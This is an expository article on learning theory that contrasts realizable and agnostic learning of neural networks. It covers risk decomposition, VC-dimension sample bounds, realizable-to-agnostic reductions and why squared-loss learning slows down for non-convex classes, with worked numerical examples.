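# Realizable and agnostic learning of neural networks: what changes when the target is not a network of the given architecture

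## What do "realizable" and "agnostic" mean for a neural network?

In machine learning theory, *realizable* and *agnostic* are settings with different assumptions about the training data. In the realizable setting, the correct answers in the data come from a model of the kind being trained, so a perfect model of that kind exists. In the agnostic setting, the answers can come from anywhere, and the learner tries to do about as well as the best model of that kind. The distinction applies to any family of models, and it matters for neural networks because engineers choose a network's size and wiring before training it, usually without knowing whether any such network can match the data.

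A neural network is a function made up of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, often adds a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Much of the theory uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for input z. The units are arranged in layers, each layer feeding the next, and training means adjusting the weights and biases until the outputs fit the data.

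### Examples, risk and OPT

An example is a pair (x, y), where the input x is a list of d numbers and y is its label. The learner gets n examples drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution. A loss measures how bad a prediction is. For numerical labels, the usual choice is the squared loss, (h(x) − y)² for a predictor h. For yes-or-no labels, it is often the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of h is its expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. The learner cannot compute the risk, but it can compute the training loss, which is the average loss on its n examples.

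The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) defines an architecture as the graph of connections between units together with the nonlinear function the units apply. An architecture therefore stands for a set of functions, one for each setting of the weights. Learning theorists call such a set a hypothesis class. OPT is the lowest risk that any function in the class reaches. It depends on the architecture and the data distribution, but not on the sample or the training method.

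### Three settings

In the realizable setting, some network f of the given architecture satisfies y = f(x) for every example, so OPT is zero. Researchers can create this setting by labelling data with one network and training another on the labels, but outside such experiments realizability is a strong assumption.

In the noisy realizable setting, each label is the network's output f(x) plus random noise with mean zero. The target function, which is the average label for each input, is still f(x). Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, calls this the conditional-mean model and allows the size of the noise to vary with the input. For yes-or-no labels, f(x) is the probability of a "yes".

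The agnostic setting drops the assumption that a network f produces the labels. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes that the labels may then be noisy, contradict one another, or follow a rule that no function in the class can express. *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (2025) gives the example of a company that wants a network to predict clicks on advertisements and fixes the number of layers, the units per layer and the type of unit in advance. No setting of the weights will predict every click, but some will do better than others, and the task is to find a good one.

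Strictly speaking, "agnostic" describes a learner's guarantee, not a dataset. An agnostic guarantee must hold for every distribution, including the realizable ones, so the realizable setting is a special case of the agnostic one. When people call data "agnostic", they usually mean that the target lies outside the class.

### One target, three architectures

Whether a problem is realizable depends on the architecture as much as on the data. For example, suppose a single input x is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, and its label is |x| with no noise.

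Two ReLU units fit this target exactly because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so the problem is realizable with that architecture and OPT is 0. *The Exploration of Error Bounds in Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) uses the same identity to build larger networks.

Now allow only one unit, max(0, wx), with weight w and no bias. If w is positive, the unit outputs 0 for every negative x. The squared error on that half is x², which adds half the average of x² over the interval, or 1/6, to the risk. On the positive half the error is (1 − w)²x², which adds (1 − w)²/6. The total is smallest at w = 1, where it equals 1/6. By symmetry, negative weights give the same minimum, and w = 0 gives 1/3. So OPT is 1/6, and more data or training time cannot lower it.

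Adding a bias to the single unit lowers the smallest achievable risk. With weight zero and bias 1/2, the unit outputs 1/2 for every input. The risk of this constant is the variance of |x|, which is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and no other weight and bias do better.

### Where the error comes from

With squared loss, the risk of any predictor splits exactly in two. Write g(x) for the target function. The difference y − g(x) averages to zero at every x, so when one expands the square the cross term disappears, and what remains is

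E[(y − h(x))²] = E[(y − g(x))²] + E[(g(x) − h(x))²].

The first term on the right is the noise, the part of the label that no function of x can predict. The second is the mean squared distance between the predictor and the target. Minimising over the architecture shows that OPT equals the noise plus the approximation error, which is the mean squared distance from the target to the closest network of the architecture. Zheng uses this identity throughout.

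A trained network normally has a higher risk than OPT. The weights that best fit the n training examples are rarely the weights with the lowest risk, and the extra risk from using them is the estimation error. Real training methods also stop before reaching the best weights for the sample, or converge to other weights, which adds the optimisation error. Bottou and Bousquet added this term to the earlier division into approximation and estimation error in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. The sum of estimation and optimisation error is the excess risk, the amount by which the learner's risk exceeds OPT.

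We can compare the four parts using made-up numbers. The model is still the single unit max(0, wx) and the target is still |x|, but the labels now have noise of variance 0.01. Suppose the best-fitting weight on a small sample is 1.1 and training stops early, at a weight of 0.7.

| Part of the risk | How it arises | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | variance of the labels around \|x\| | 0.0100 |
| Approximation error | w = 1 against the target | 0.1667 |
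| Estimation error | w = 1.1 against w = 1 | 0.0017 |
| Optimisation error | w = 0.7 against w = 1.1 | 0.0133 |
| Total | risk at w = 0.7 | 0.1917 |

Better training and more data would together remove about 0.015 of the 0.19. Adding a second unit would make it possible to remove most of the rest. The optimisation error can be negative under this definition. If training had stopped at w = 1 on its way to 1.1, the network would have had a lower risk than the best fit to the sample. The survey *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) avoids this by measuring optimisation error as a gap in training loss, which cannot be negative.

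The settings differ in the two parts that make up OPT:

| Setting | Noise | Approximation error | OPT under squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable | zero | zero | zero |
| Noisy realizable | the noise variance | zero | the noise variance |
| Agnostic | anything | anything | the sum of the two |

Estimation and optimisation error can occur in all three. Training loss is easier to interpret in the realizable setting because some weights fit the sample exactly, so a loss above zero means that the optimiser has not minimised it. In the agnostic setting, the same loss could also mean that the optimiser found the best possible weights but the architecture was too small to fit the sample.

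Writers use "approximation error" in two ways. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use it for all of OPT, including noise, and mention in a footnote that other writers subtract the noise first. Zheng subtracts it, as do Bottou and Bousquet.

### Close to the best network, or close to the target?

A learner succeeds in the realizable sense if, for every distribution with OPT = 0, its risk is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample. It succeeds in the agnostic sense if, for every distribution, its risk is at most OPT + ε with the same probability. In both cases, the number of examples needed, called the sample complexity, may depend only on ε, δ and the class.

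An agnostic guarantee ensures that the learner does nearly as well as the best network of the architecture. That network may itself be a poor fit, so the guarantee does not ensure that the learner learns the target. In the |x| example without noise, a learner that trains the single unit without a bias and ends with a risk of 0.167 has met the agnostic requirement almost perfectly. A rule that always answers 1/2, without looking at x or any data, has half that risk.

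Agnostic learning compares a learner's error with OPT because no learner can guarantee a small error on every target. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version of the "no free lunch" theorem for yes-or-no labels. It states that for every learning method, and every sample size smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a noiseless target on which the method has at least a 1/7 chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more. The proof uses the fact that the sample leaves at least half of the inputs unseen, and the labels on those inputs could be anything. A learner therefore needs some prior belief about the target. In the realizable setting, the belief is that the target is in the class. The agnostic guarantee holds without any such belief, but it is useful only if there is some other reason to think that OPT is small, such as knowledge of the problem or a theorem about what networks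 can approximate.

The two goals coincide when the approximation error is zero. By the identity above, a risk within ε of OPT then means a mean squared distance of at most ε from the target, even when the labels are very noisy. It is therefore useful to separate noise from approximation error, although OPT includes both. Zheng studies ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs, one hidden layer of k units, no biases, and non-negative output weights that sum to at most one. For arbitrary labels with a bounded second moment, Zheng's algorithm reaches a risk of at most the noise, plus ε, plus the approximation error times a factor that grows roughly as k³. This factor seriously weakens the bound when the target lies outside the class. But it doesn't multiply the noise, so when the target lies inside the class, the learner still comes within a mean squared distance of ε from it. A bound of the form "k³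 times OPT" would multiply the noise as well, so it would guarantee very little for noisy labels.

### Where the terms come from

The realizable setting goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which studied the learning of yes-or-no concepts. Valiant assumed that some program from a known class computes the concept. The learner gets random positive examples and an oracle that reports whether a chosen input belongs to the concept. The learner must, in polynomial time and with high probability, produce a program from the same class that gives no false positives and misses only a small fraction of the positive cases. Later writers relaxed the ban on false positives, and the model became known as PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct".

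David Haussler generalised it in 1992 with neural networks explicitly in mind. He replaced the target program with an arbitrary joint distribution over inputs and outcomes, allowed outcomes other than yes and no, and judged the learner by how its expected loss compared with that of the best rule in a fixed set. A leading example of such a set was the functions that one network computes as its weights vary.

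Kearns, Schapire and Sellie introduced the term "agnostic" in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (1994). They chose the word, from a root meaning "not known", to stress that the designer of a learning algorithm may know nothing about the target beforehand. After Haussler had studied how many examples a learner needs, they studied how much computation it needs and found evidence that the amount is often discouragingly large.

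They also separated two sets of functions that earlier definitions had tended to merge. The learner picks its output from the hypothesis class, and the risk of that output must come within ε of the lowest risk in the touchstone class. For neural networks, the touchstone class is typically the set of networks with the given architecture, and OPT is the lowest risk in that set.

A proper learner must output a network of the given architecture, while an improper learner may output something else, such as a wider network. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David remark that there is nothing improper about this, and prefer the term "representation independent". Valiant's original learner was proper. An improper learner can have a risk below OPT, which a proper learner never can. For example, if the comparison class is the single unit max(0, wx) and the target is |x| without noise, OPT is 1/6, but a learner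 that may output two units can reach a risk of 0.

The usual reason for improper learning is computational, since a larger output class can make the search easier. Kearns and colleagues give a classical example from logic, in which algorithms can efficiently learn formulas that are an OR of k ANDs if they may output a more expressive type of formula.

An early positive result for networks also let the learner output a network of a different architecture. Maass, in *Agnostic PAC-Learning of Functions on Analog Neural Nets*, covered all three settings with one theorem: examples that a network computes exactly, examples with noise added to a network's output, and examples that no network fits. For a network with a fixed number of weights, Maass's algorithm finds weights for a companion network whose risk is within ε of the best the original can achieve. When the original has piecewise linear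 units, one hidden layer and a single output, it can serve as its own companion, which makes the learner proper. Otherwise the construction may need a different and larger network. Zheng's learner is also improper. It outputs a number of units proportional to k log(2/ε) when competing with networks of k units on arbitrary labels, and at most 2k units in the noisy realizable setting.

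## How many examples does a network of fixed size need in each setting?

For yes-or-no labels, the number of examples needed depends on the architecture almost entirely through its VC dimension, V. A learner needs about V/ε examples in the realizable setting and about V/ε² in the agnostic setting. These counts ignore computing time and assume that the learner can find the weights that best fit its sample.

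### The VC dimension

A class of classifiers shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling those inputs yes or no, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The class can fit any labels on a shattered set, so a perfect fit there is no evidence that the learner has found a pattern.

A threshold unit with one input outputs 1 if wx + b > 0 and 0 otherwise. It can label two distinct points in all four ways. It cannot label three points 1, 0, 1 from left to right, because its output changes at most once along the line. So its VC dimension is 2.

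A network that feeds two such units into a third has seven weights, counting biases. Its output can change up to twice along the line, which is enough for all eight labellings of three points. The pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 on four points needs three changes, so the VC dimension is 3.

For larger networks nobody computes the VC dimension V exactly, but there are good bounds. *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1989) bounds it for networks of threshold units by counting labellings. A unit with w weights can split n points in at most (en/w)^w ways, and the splits made by earlier units determine what later units receive. Multiplying over all U units gives at most (eUn/W)^W labellings for a network with W weights in total. Shattering n points takes 2^n labellings, and the network has fewer than that when n = 2W log₂(eU), so V is at most 2W log₂(eU).

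For the seven-weight network this bound is 42 and the true value is 3, so the bound can be very loose. Wolfgang Maass later showed that its growth rate is right by constructing threshold networks whose VC dimension grows as W log W.

### Depth and ReLU units

Depth does not appear in the threshold bound, but it matters for ReLU networks. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension among networks with W weights, L layers and piecewise-linear units lies between

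c·WL log(W/L) and C·WL log W,

where c and C are constants. Unless L is almost as large as W, the two expressions agree up to a constant factor.

The lower bound comes from a network that stores labels in the binary digits of its weights. One version has 1,322 weights in 53 layers and shatters 10,000 inputs. A thousand of the weights hold ten labels each, one per binary digit. The first layer selects the weight that belongs to the given input, and the later layers extract its digits one at a time until they reach the right one. A ReLU unit can pass the remaining digits on to the next layer, but a threshold unit cannot, because it outputs a single bit. Ordinary training is unlikely to find such weights, but they still count toward the VC dimension, which covers every setting of the weights.

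Weights near the input also raise the upper bound more than weights near the output, because their effects pass through more layers. The same bounds hold for the pseudo-dimension, the counterpart of the VC dimension for networks with real-valued outputs.

*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) extends the analysis to Transformers, the networks behind most language models, which read a sequence of T tokens and use an operation called attention to move information between positions. It shows that their VC dimension is of order at most WL log(TW), and that some architectures reach order WL log(TW/L). The bound grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, so with a billion weights, going from a thousand tokens to a million raises log(TW) by a quarter. These results are for "hard" attention, in which each position reads only from the highest-scoring positions.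 The more usual softmax attention can simulate sigmoid units, for which the known bounds are much worse.

### Why the realizable setting needs about V/ε examples

In the realizable setting, some network makes no mistakes, so the learner can discard any network as soon as it makes a mistake. A network with risk above ε gets all n independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). With ε = 0.01, such a network gets all 100 examples right with probability at most 37%, and all 500 with probability less than 1%.

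The learner has to rule out all the bad networks at once. If there were only M of them, the chance that any survives would be at most M·e^(−εn), and this drops below δ at

n = (ln M + ln(1/δ))/ε.

An architecture has infinitely many settings of the weights, but on any n inputs (with n at least V) they produce at most (en/V)^V different labellings. A more careful argument lets this number replace M, so ln M becomes V times a logarithm. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) uses an explicit version, in which the probability that some network fits all n examples and still has risk above ε is at most 2(13/ε)^(2V)·e^(−εn/4). This bound becomes small once n passes roughly (8V/ε) ln(13/ε). For V = 10,000 and ε = 0.1 that is 3.9 million examples, while V/ε is only 100,000. Most of the difference comes from the constants, and some from the logarithm.

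For some classes, no proper learner can avoid the logarithm, as Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) recount in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*. An improper learner can avoid it, and Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved that a very simple one does. It splits the sample into three equal parts, trains one network on each part until that network makes no mistakes there, and takes a majority vote of the three. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the networks are wrong, and the proof shows that the errors of independently trained networks overlap very little. The risk is then at most 10⁷·(V + ln(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

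In the worst case, every learner needs on the order of V/ε examples. Suppose the architecture shatters V inputs, and the distribution puts nearly all its probability on one of them and spreads the remaining 4ε evenly over the rest. The labels of these rare inputs could be anything, so the learner has to guess the ones it has not seen, and on average it gets half of them wrong. Its risk falls to about ε only once it has seen half of the rare inputs, which takes on the order of V/ε examples.

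### Why the agnostic setting needs about V/ε²

In the agnostic setting, even the best network makes mistakes, so a mistake does not rule a network out. The learner has to compare error rates, which it can only estimate from a random sample.

Compare the best network, with risk OPT, to another with risk OPT + ε. Labels are yes or no, so wherever the two networks disagree exactly one of them is wrong. They therefore disagree on at most a fraction 2·OPT + ε of inputs, and only examples from that fraction help to tell them apart. Over n examples, the difference between their training errors averages ε and has a standard deviation of at most √((2·OPT + ε)/n). For the difference to stand out from the randomness, the standard deviation has to be smaller than ε, which means

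n > (2·OPT + ε)/ε².

When OPT = 0, the right-hand side is 1/ε, as in the realizable argument. When OPT is fixed at a positive value, the right-hand side grows as 1/ε² as ε shrinks. With ε = 0.01, the comparison takes about 100 examples when OPT = 0 and about 5,100 when OPT = 0.25.

Choosing among all the networks of an architecture multiplies these numbers by about V, for the same reason as before. With V = 10,000 and a target accuracy of ε = 0.01, learning takes on the order of a million examples in the realizable setting and a hundred million in the agnostic one. Halving ε doubles the first number and quadruples the second.

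The simplest agnostic learner picks the network with the fewest training mistakes. As Hanneke and colleagues explain, its excess risk is at most of order √((V + ln(1/δ))/n), and no learner, proper or improper, can improve on this order in the worst case, even by voting.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies noiseless targets outside the class. The sample complexity then depends on the diameter of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which two of its members disagree. If the diameter is a finite K, the sample complexity grows as 1/ε, with a factor of about K^(1/3)·V^(2/3) when δ is fixed. The learner combines the best-fitting member of the class with a memory of the labels it has seen. If the diameter is infinite, the sample complexity grows as 1/ε² even without label noise, and for some classes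 as V/ε².

ReLU networks with real-valued inputs belong to the slow group. Their outputs vary continuously, so an architecture that shatters V points can also shatter V small neighbourhoods around them, giving every input in a neighbourhood the same label. A noiseless target can assign both labels within each neighbourhood, in slightly unequal proportions. Memorising examples doesn't help, because each neighbourhood contains infinitely many other inputs. The learner has to estimate the proportions, as it would with noisy labels. This takes on the order of V/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, by a lower bound of Ben-David and Urner.

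### Ten examples per weight

Baum and Haussler's work also gave theoretical support to a rule of thumb about network size. They considered a network of threshold units with W weights and U units, and a sample of at least

n = (32W/ε) ln(32U/ε)

examples. If a learner finds weights that misclassify at most a fraction ε/2 of the sample, then with probability at least 1 − 8e^(−1.5W) the network misclassifies at most a fraction ε of future examples.

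Dropping the constant and the logarithm leaves W/ε. For 90% accuracy, ε is 0.1, so the rule is ten training examples per weight. Baum and Haussler credited this rule to Bernard Widrow and noted that it seemed to work fairly well in practice. For 10,000 weights, 100 units and ε = 0.1, their theorem requires 33 million examples, while the rule gives 100,000. They called their constants crude and expected the true ones to be closer to 1.

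Their result does not assume that a target network exists, and the labels can come from any process, including a random one. The number of examples still grows as 1/ε, apart from the logarithm, rather than 1/ε², because of the condition on the training error. If the learner meets that condition, the resulting network has risk at most ε, so OPT is also at most ε, and in the comparison above the number of examples needed is of order 1/ε when OPT is that small. If the best network of the architecture errs on 20% of inputs, a learner with that many examples will almost certainly not reach a training error of 5%, and the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem therefore covers problems that are close to realizable, and the learner can check from its training error whether its problem is one of them.

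They also proved a lower bound for fully connected networks with one hidden layer. Any learning method that uses fewer than order W/ε examples will, for some distribution that the network could fit perfectly, have at least a 1% chance of ending with risk above ε. They showed too that if a designer who does not know how complex the rule is starts with a large network and lets training set many of the weights to zero, the number of examples needed depends mainly on the number of remaining weights and only logarithmically on the size of the original network.

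Many modern networks have more weights than training examples, so the rule of thumb cannot explain why they work.

### One bound for both settings

The comparison of two networks gave a requirement of about V(OPT + ε)/ε² examples for a whole architecture. Solving for ε gives the excess risk that n examples allow:

excess risk ≈ √(OPT·V/n) + V/n.

When OPT = 0, this expression reduces to the realizable rate, V/n. When OPT is well above zero and the sample is large, the square root dominates and gives the agnostic rate. Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi proved lower bounds that add up to this expression, but no one found a learner that reaches it for every value of OPT until 2026.

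Picking the network with the fewest training mistakes comes close, but its square-root term has an extra factor of √(ln(1/OPT)), which is about 2.1 at OPT = 0.01, and its V/n term has an extra factor of ln(n/V). Hanneke and colleagues proved that every proper learner incurs the √(ln(1/OPT)) factor on some classes. They also built an improper learner that avoids it, but its V/n term still had a factor of ln⁵(n/V). *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) removed that factor as well. Its learner does not need to know OPT in advance, and with probability at least 1 − δ its excess risk is at most 2·10⁸ times the expression above, with V replaced by V + log(48/δ).

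Here is what the expression gives for V = 10,000 and n = 1,000,000 if we drop the constant:

| OPT | √(OPT·V/n) | V/n | Excess risk | Total risk | Examples for an excess of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 2.6 million |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 27 million |

The two terms are equal when OPT = V/n. Below that value the problem behaves as if it were realizable, and above it the mismatch or noise determines how quickly more examples help. This threshold falls as n grows. An OPT of 0.01 is below it at 100,000 examples, where V/n is 0.1 and the square-root term is only about 0.03. The same OPT is above it at 100 million examples, where V/n is 0.0001 and the square-root term is ten times larger.

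Because of the constant 2·10⁸, these results don't give usable sample sizes. With a million examples, the proven bound on the risk in the first row is about two million, although a risk cannot exceed 1. Lowering that bound to 0.01 would take 2·10¹⁴ examples. The learner is also impractical, because it assigns a direction to every edge of a cube with one corner for each possible labelling of a set of examples, and the number of corners doubles with every example. The theorem does establish how the number of examples needed grows with V, ε and OPT, so the table is best used to compare its rows.

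With the 0–1 loss, this bound is the same whether the best network errs because the labels are noisy or because the architecture is too small, since OPT enters the formula as a single number. For squared loss, covered in the next section, the cause of the error affects the rate.

All of these rates are worst cases over data distributions, and the worst distribution may change with n. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, studied how fast the excess risk falls when the distribution stays fixed as n grows. For every class with a finite VC dimension, some learner eventually does better than 1/√n on every distribution. If the class is finite, the excess risk can fall exponentially fast. In principle, this covers any network whose weights are stored with a fixed number of bits. But the constants in these rates depend on the distribution, so the rates can't be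 used to work out how many examples are enough for a particular problem.

### Turning a realizable learner into an agnostic one

In classification, a class that one can learn in the realizable setting is also learnable in the agnostic setting. The classical proof goes through the VC dimension, which has to be finite in both cases. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, found a direct argument that treats the realizable learner as a black box. It has three steps:

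1. Draw a set of inputs without labels, large enough for the realizable learner, and a separate set of labelled examples.
2. For every labelling of the unlabelled inputs that some network of the architecture could produce, run the realizable learner on that labelling and keep its output as a candidate.
3. Return the candidate with the fewest mistakes on the labelled examples.

The procedure tries every labelling of the unlabelled inputs, including the one given by the best network of the architecture, which has risk OPT. In that run, the labels match a network of the architecture exactly, so the realizable guarantee applies. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the learner's output differs from the best network on at most a fraction ε/2 of inputs, so its risk is at most OPT + ε/2. The procedure produces finitely many candidates, so a large enough labelled set estimates all their risks to within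 ε/4 at once, and the candidate with the fewest mistakes on that set has risk at most OPT + ε.

The realizable learner needs only its usual number of unlabelled inputs, of order V/ε up to a logarithmic factor. Step 3 needs about (V ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε² labelled examples, which is the agnostic rate with an extra factor of ln(1/ε) on the V term. The 1/ε² arises because this step compares noisy error rates. If the realizable learner succeeds only for certain input distributions, such as Gaussian ones, the same argument gives an agnostic learner for those distributions.

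When labels are real-valued, a class can be learnable in the realizable setting but not in the agnostic one. Suppose the far decimal places of every output encode which function produced it. A single noiseless example then identifies the function, but even slight noise destroys the code. Hopkins and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that a rounded version of the class also be learnable.

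A related reduction works when examples arrive one at a time and an opponent may choose them. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel, 2025) studies this setting for networks of sign units. If a learner makes at most M mistakes whenever some network fits every label, then another learner, over T rounds with arbitrary labels, makes about √(MT) more mistakes than the best network, up to logarithmic factors. Per round, this is at most M/T mistakes in the realizable case and about √(M/T) more mistakes than the best network in the agnostic case, which matches the difference between V/n and √(V/n).

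The three-step procedure uses data efficiently but is extremely slow. With V = 10,000 and 100,000 unlabelled inputs, the bound on the number of candidates, (en/V)^V, has more than 14,000 digits. The labelled sample only has to grow with the natural logarithm of that bound, about 33,000, but the procedure has to run the realizable learner once for each candidate. In simple cases there are few labellings to try. A threshold unit with one input can label n distinct points in only 2n ways, and *Private Realizable-to-Agnostic Transformation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2025) lists thresholds and axis-aligned rectangles among the classes whose labellings one can enumerate efficiently.

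No version of the reduction can be fast for networks in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A single threshold unit with many inputs is enough to show this. A learner can find suitable weights for it efficiently in the realizable setting, but doing so in the agnostic setting is computationally hard. A fast general reduction would give an efficient algorithm for the agnostic setting too.

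## Why can squared-loss learning slow down when the target lies outside the class?

With squared loss, noise alone does not slow learning. If the target is a network of the given architecture, about V/ε noisy examples are enough for an excess risk of ε, up to logarithms, where V is now the pseudo-dimension. If the target lies outside the class, a proper learner may need on the order of 1/ε² examples, because networks of a fixed size form a non-convex set of functions.

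### The average of two networks

A set of functions is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Linear functions form a convex set, but networks of a fixed size generally do not, because the average of two networks with k hidden units can need 2k units. For example, max(0, x) and max(0, −x) take one unit each, but their average, |x|/2, takes two. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) proved that no fixed architecture gives a convex set, except possibly when the activation function is a polynomial. For ReLU and sigmoid units, the set stays non-convex even after adding every function within a fixed distance of it, however large that distance is.

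Averages matter because of an identity for squared loss. For any target g and predictors f₁ and f₂,

E[(½(f₁ + f₂) − g)²] = ½E[(f₁ − g)²] + ½E[(f₂ − g)²] − ¼E[(f₁ − f₂)²].

The averaged predictor's risk is thus lower than the mean of the two predictors' risks by a quarter of the mean squared distance between them. In a convex class, the averaged predictor is also a member, so its risk cannot be below OPT. Therefore, if f₁ and f₂ both have excess risk at most ε, the mean squared distance between them is at most 4ε.

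If the target belongs to the class, any two nearly optimal predictors are close to each other, whether or not the class is convex. The excess risk of a predictor is then its mean squared distance from the target, so two predictors with excess risk at most ε are within mean squared distance 4ε of each other. Two nearly optimal predictors can be far apart only when the class is non-convex and the target is outside it.

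The distance between two predictors matters for the same reason as in classification, where only the inputs on which two networks disagree help to tell them apart. With squared loss and n training examples, the difference in training loss randomly fluctuates by roughly the distance between the predictors divided by √n. Detecting a gap of ε in their expected losses therefore takes about 1/ε examples if their mean squared distance is about ε, and about 1/ε² if their distance stays fixed as ε shrinks.

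### A tie between two weights

Suppose the class is again the single unit max(0, wx), with w between −1 and 1 and x uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, and the labels are |x| plus normally distributed noise of variance σ². The weights w = 1 and w = −1 tie for the best fit, each with approximation error 1/6. The two functions differ by x, so the mean squared distance between them is 1/3. By the identity, their average has an error of 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12, but a proper learner cannot output it because it is not in the class.

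With an exact tie it doesn't matter which weight the learner picks. Now tilt the target slightly, to |x| + tx for a small t of either sign. On the right half the target is (1 + t)x, and on the left half it is (1 − t)|x|. The errors become

- for w = 1: (t² + (1 − t)²)/6,
- for w = −1: ((1 + t)² + t²)/6.

The second minus the first is 4t/6 = 2t/3, so the best weight jumps from −1 to 1 as t passes through zero. For small t, every weight of the wrong sign has an excess risk of nearly 2|t|/3.

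The learner has to determine the sign of t. Suppose everything except t is known. The best estimate of t from n examples has a standard deviation of about σ√(3/n), which equals |t| when n = 3σ²/t². At that sample size the learner still gets the sign wrong about one time in six, and with far fewer examples it does little better than chance. An excess risk of ε corresponds to |t| = 3ε/2, so avoiding that excess risk takes about 4σ²/(3ε²) examples.

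If the target is instead max(0, x/2), which is inside the class, and the noise is the same, the least-squares weight has a variance of about 6σ²/n around 1/2. An error in the weight increases the risk by one sixth of its square, so the expected excess risk is about σ²/n. A weight of the wrong sign has an excess risk of at least 1/24, so a modest sample rules it out.

Here are the sample sizes for σ² = 0.25:

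| Excess risk | Target max(0, x/2) | Target \|x\| + tx, with the hardest t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 3,300 |
| 0.001 | 250 | 330,000 |
| 0.0001 | 2,500 | 33 million |

The class, the inputs and the noise are the same in both columns.

### The theorem and its correction

Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (1998), in *The importance of convexity in learning with squared loss*, claimed that learning slows down for every class whose closure is not convex. The closure consists of the class and the functions that its members approach but never reach. For example, two ReLU units with ever larger weights approach a step from 0 to 1, though no finite weights produce one. By their theorem, a proper learner for such a class needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² examples to guarantee a loss within ε of OPT with probability 1 − δ on every distribution. If the class is convex and V is finite, on the order of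 (V ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples suffice.

The proof uses a proper learner to detect which way a coin is biased. *Agnostic Learning and Single Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Lee, 1996), the doctoral thesis behind the paper, gives the details. The proof starts from a target with two equally good best approximations in the class and shifts it slightly towards each one to get two new targets. Coin tosses then generate labels whose average is one new target if the coin favours heads and the other if it favours tails. A successful learner outputs a function nearer to the correct approximation, which reveals the bias. Detecting a bias of size ε takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² tosses, so the learner needs at least that many examples.

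This argument does not depend on the size of the class. Lee's smallest case has two predictors, the constants 0 and 1, and labels that are 1 with probability p. The predictors' risks are p and 1 − p, so when p is close to 1/2 the learner needs on the order of 1/ε² examples to choose between them. If it could output any constant, it would output the average of the n labels, and its expected excess risk would be p(1 − p)/n.

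The proof assumed without justification that every non-convex class has a tied target of the required kind, including one with bounded values. Mendelson and Williamson pointed out this gap in *Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes* (2002) but did not settle whether the theorem was true. Lee, Bartlett and Williamson acknowledged the error in *Correction to "The Importance of Convexity in Learning With Squared Loss"* (2008). A tied target always exists, but they did not know whether a bounded one always does. They could prove it for finite-dimensional classes, where projecting the tied target onto the span of the class keeps the tie and makes the target bounded.

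The corrected theorem covers the networks of interest here. If the data distribution sits on finitely many inputs, each network reduces to a finite list of outputs, and the theorem applies as long as the closure of the set of these lists is not convex. Lee and colleagues note that this closure is not convex for linear combinations of a fixed number of threshold units. Such a class contains every multiple of its members, so if it were convex it would also contain all their sums. Sums of enough threshold units can match any labels on any number of points, so the class would have infinite pseudo-dimension, but a fixed number of units gives a finite one. The same argument works for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and unrestricted output weights. The gap never affected the single unit with |w| ≤ 1, because the example above supplies a bounded tied target directly.

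### Most targets are not near a tie

The lower bound concerns the worst target for each sample size n. Mendelson (2008), in *Lower Bounds for the Empirical Minimization Algorithm*, stresses that this target may change as n grows, so the theorem does not show that learning stays slow on any fixed target.

He also gives a more explicit construction, without label noise, for the learner that picks the function with the lowest training loss. In the single-unit example, the right half of the target stays at x and the left half becomes b|x|, with b slightly below 1. The best weight is then w = 1, and the best negative weight has an excess risk of (1 − b²)/6, which is about 0.0043 for b = 0.987. In a sample of 10,000 examples, the negative inputs may by chance be slightly more numerous or larger in magnitude than the positive ones, and the difference in training loss between the two weights has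 a standard deviation of about 0.0045. The learner therefore picks the wrong sign about one time in six. With 100,000 examples it almost never makes this mistake for b = 0.987, but it still does for b = 0.996.

So for any fixed b below 1, the slow phase ends. Mendelson and Williamson showed that "most" targets allow fast rates even when the class is not convex, with bounds that depend on how far the target is from the set of tied targets. *Obtaining fast error rates in nonconvex situations* (Mendelson, 2008) extended this to every reasonable fixed target.

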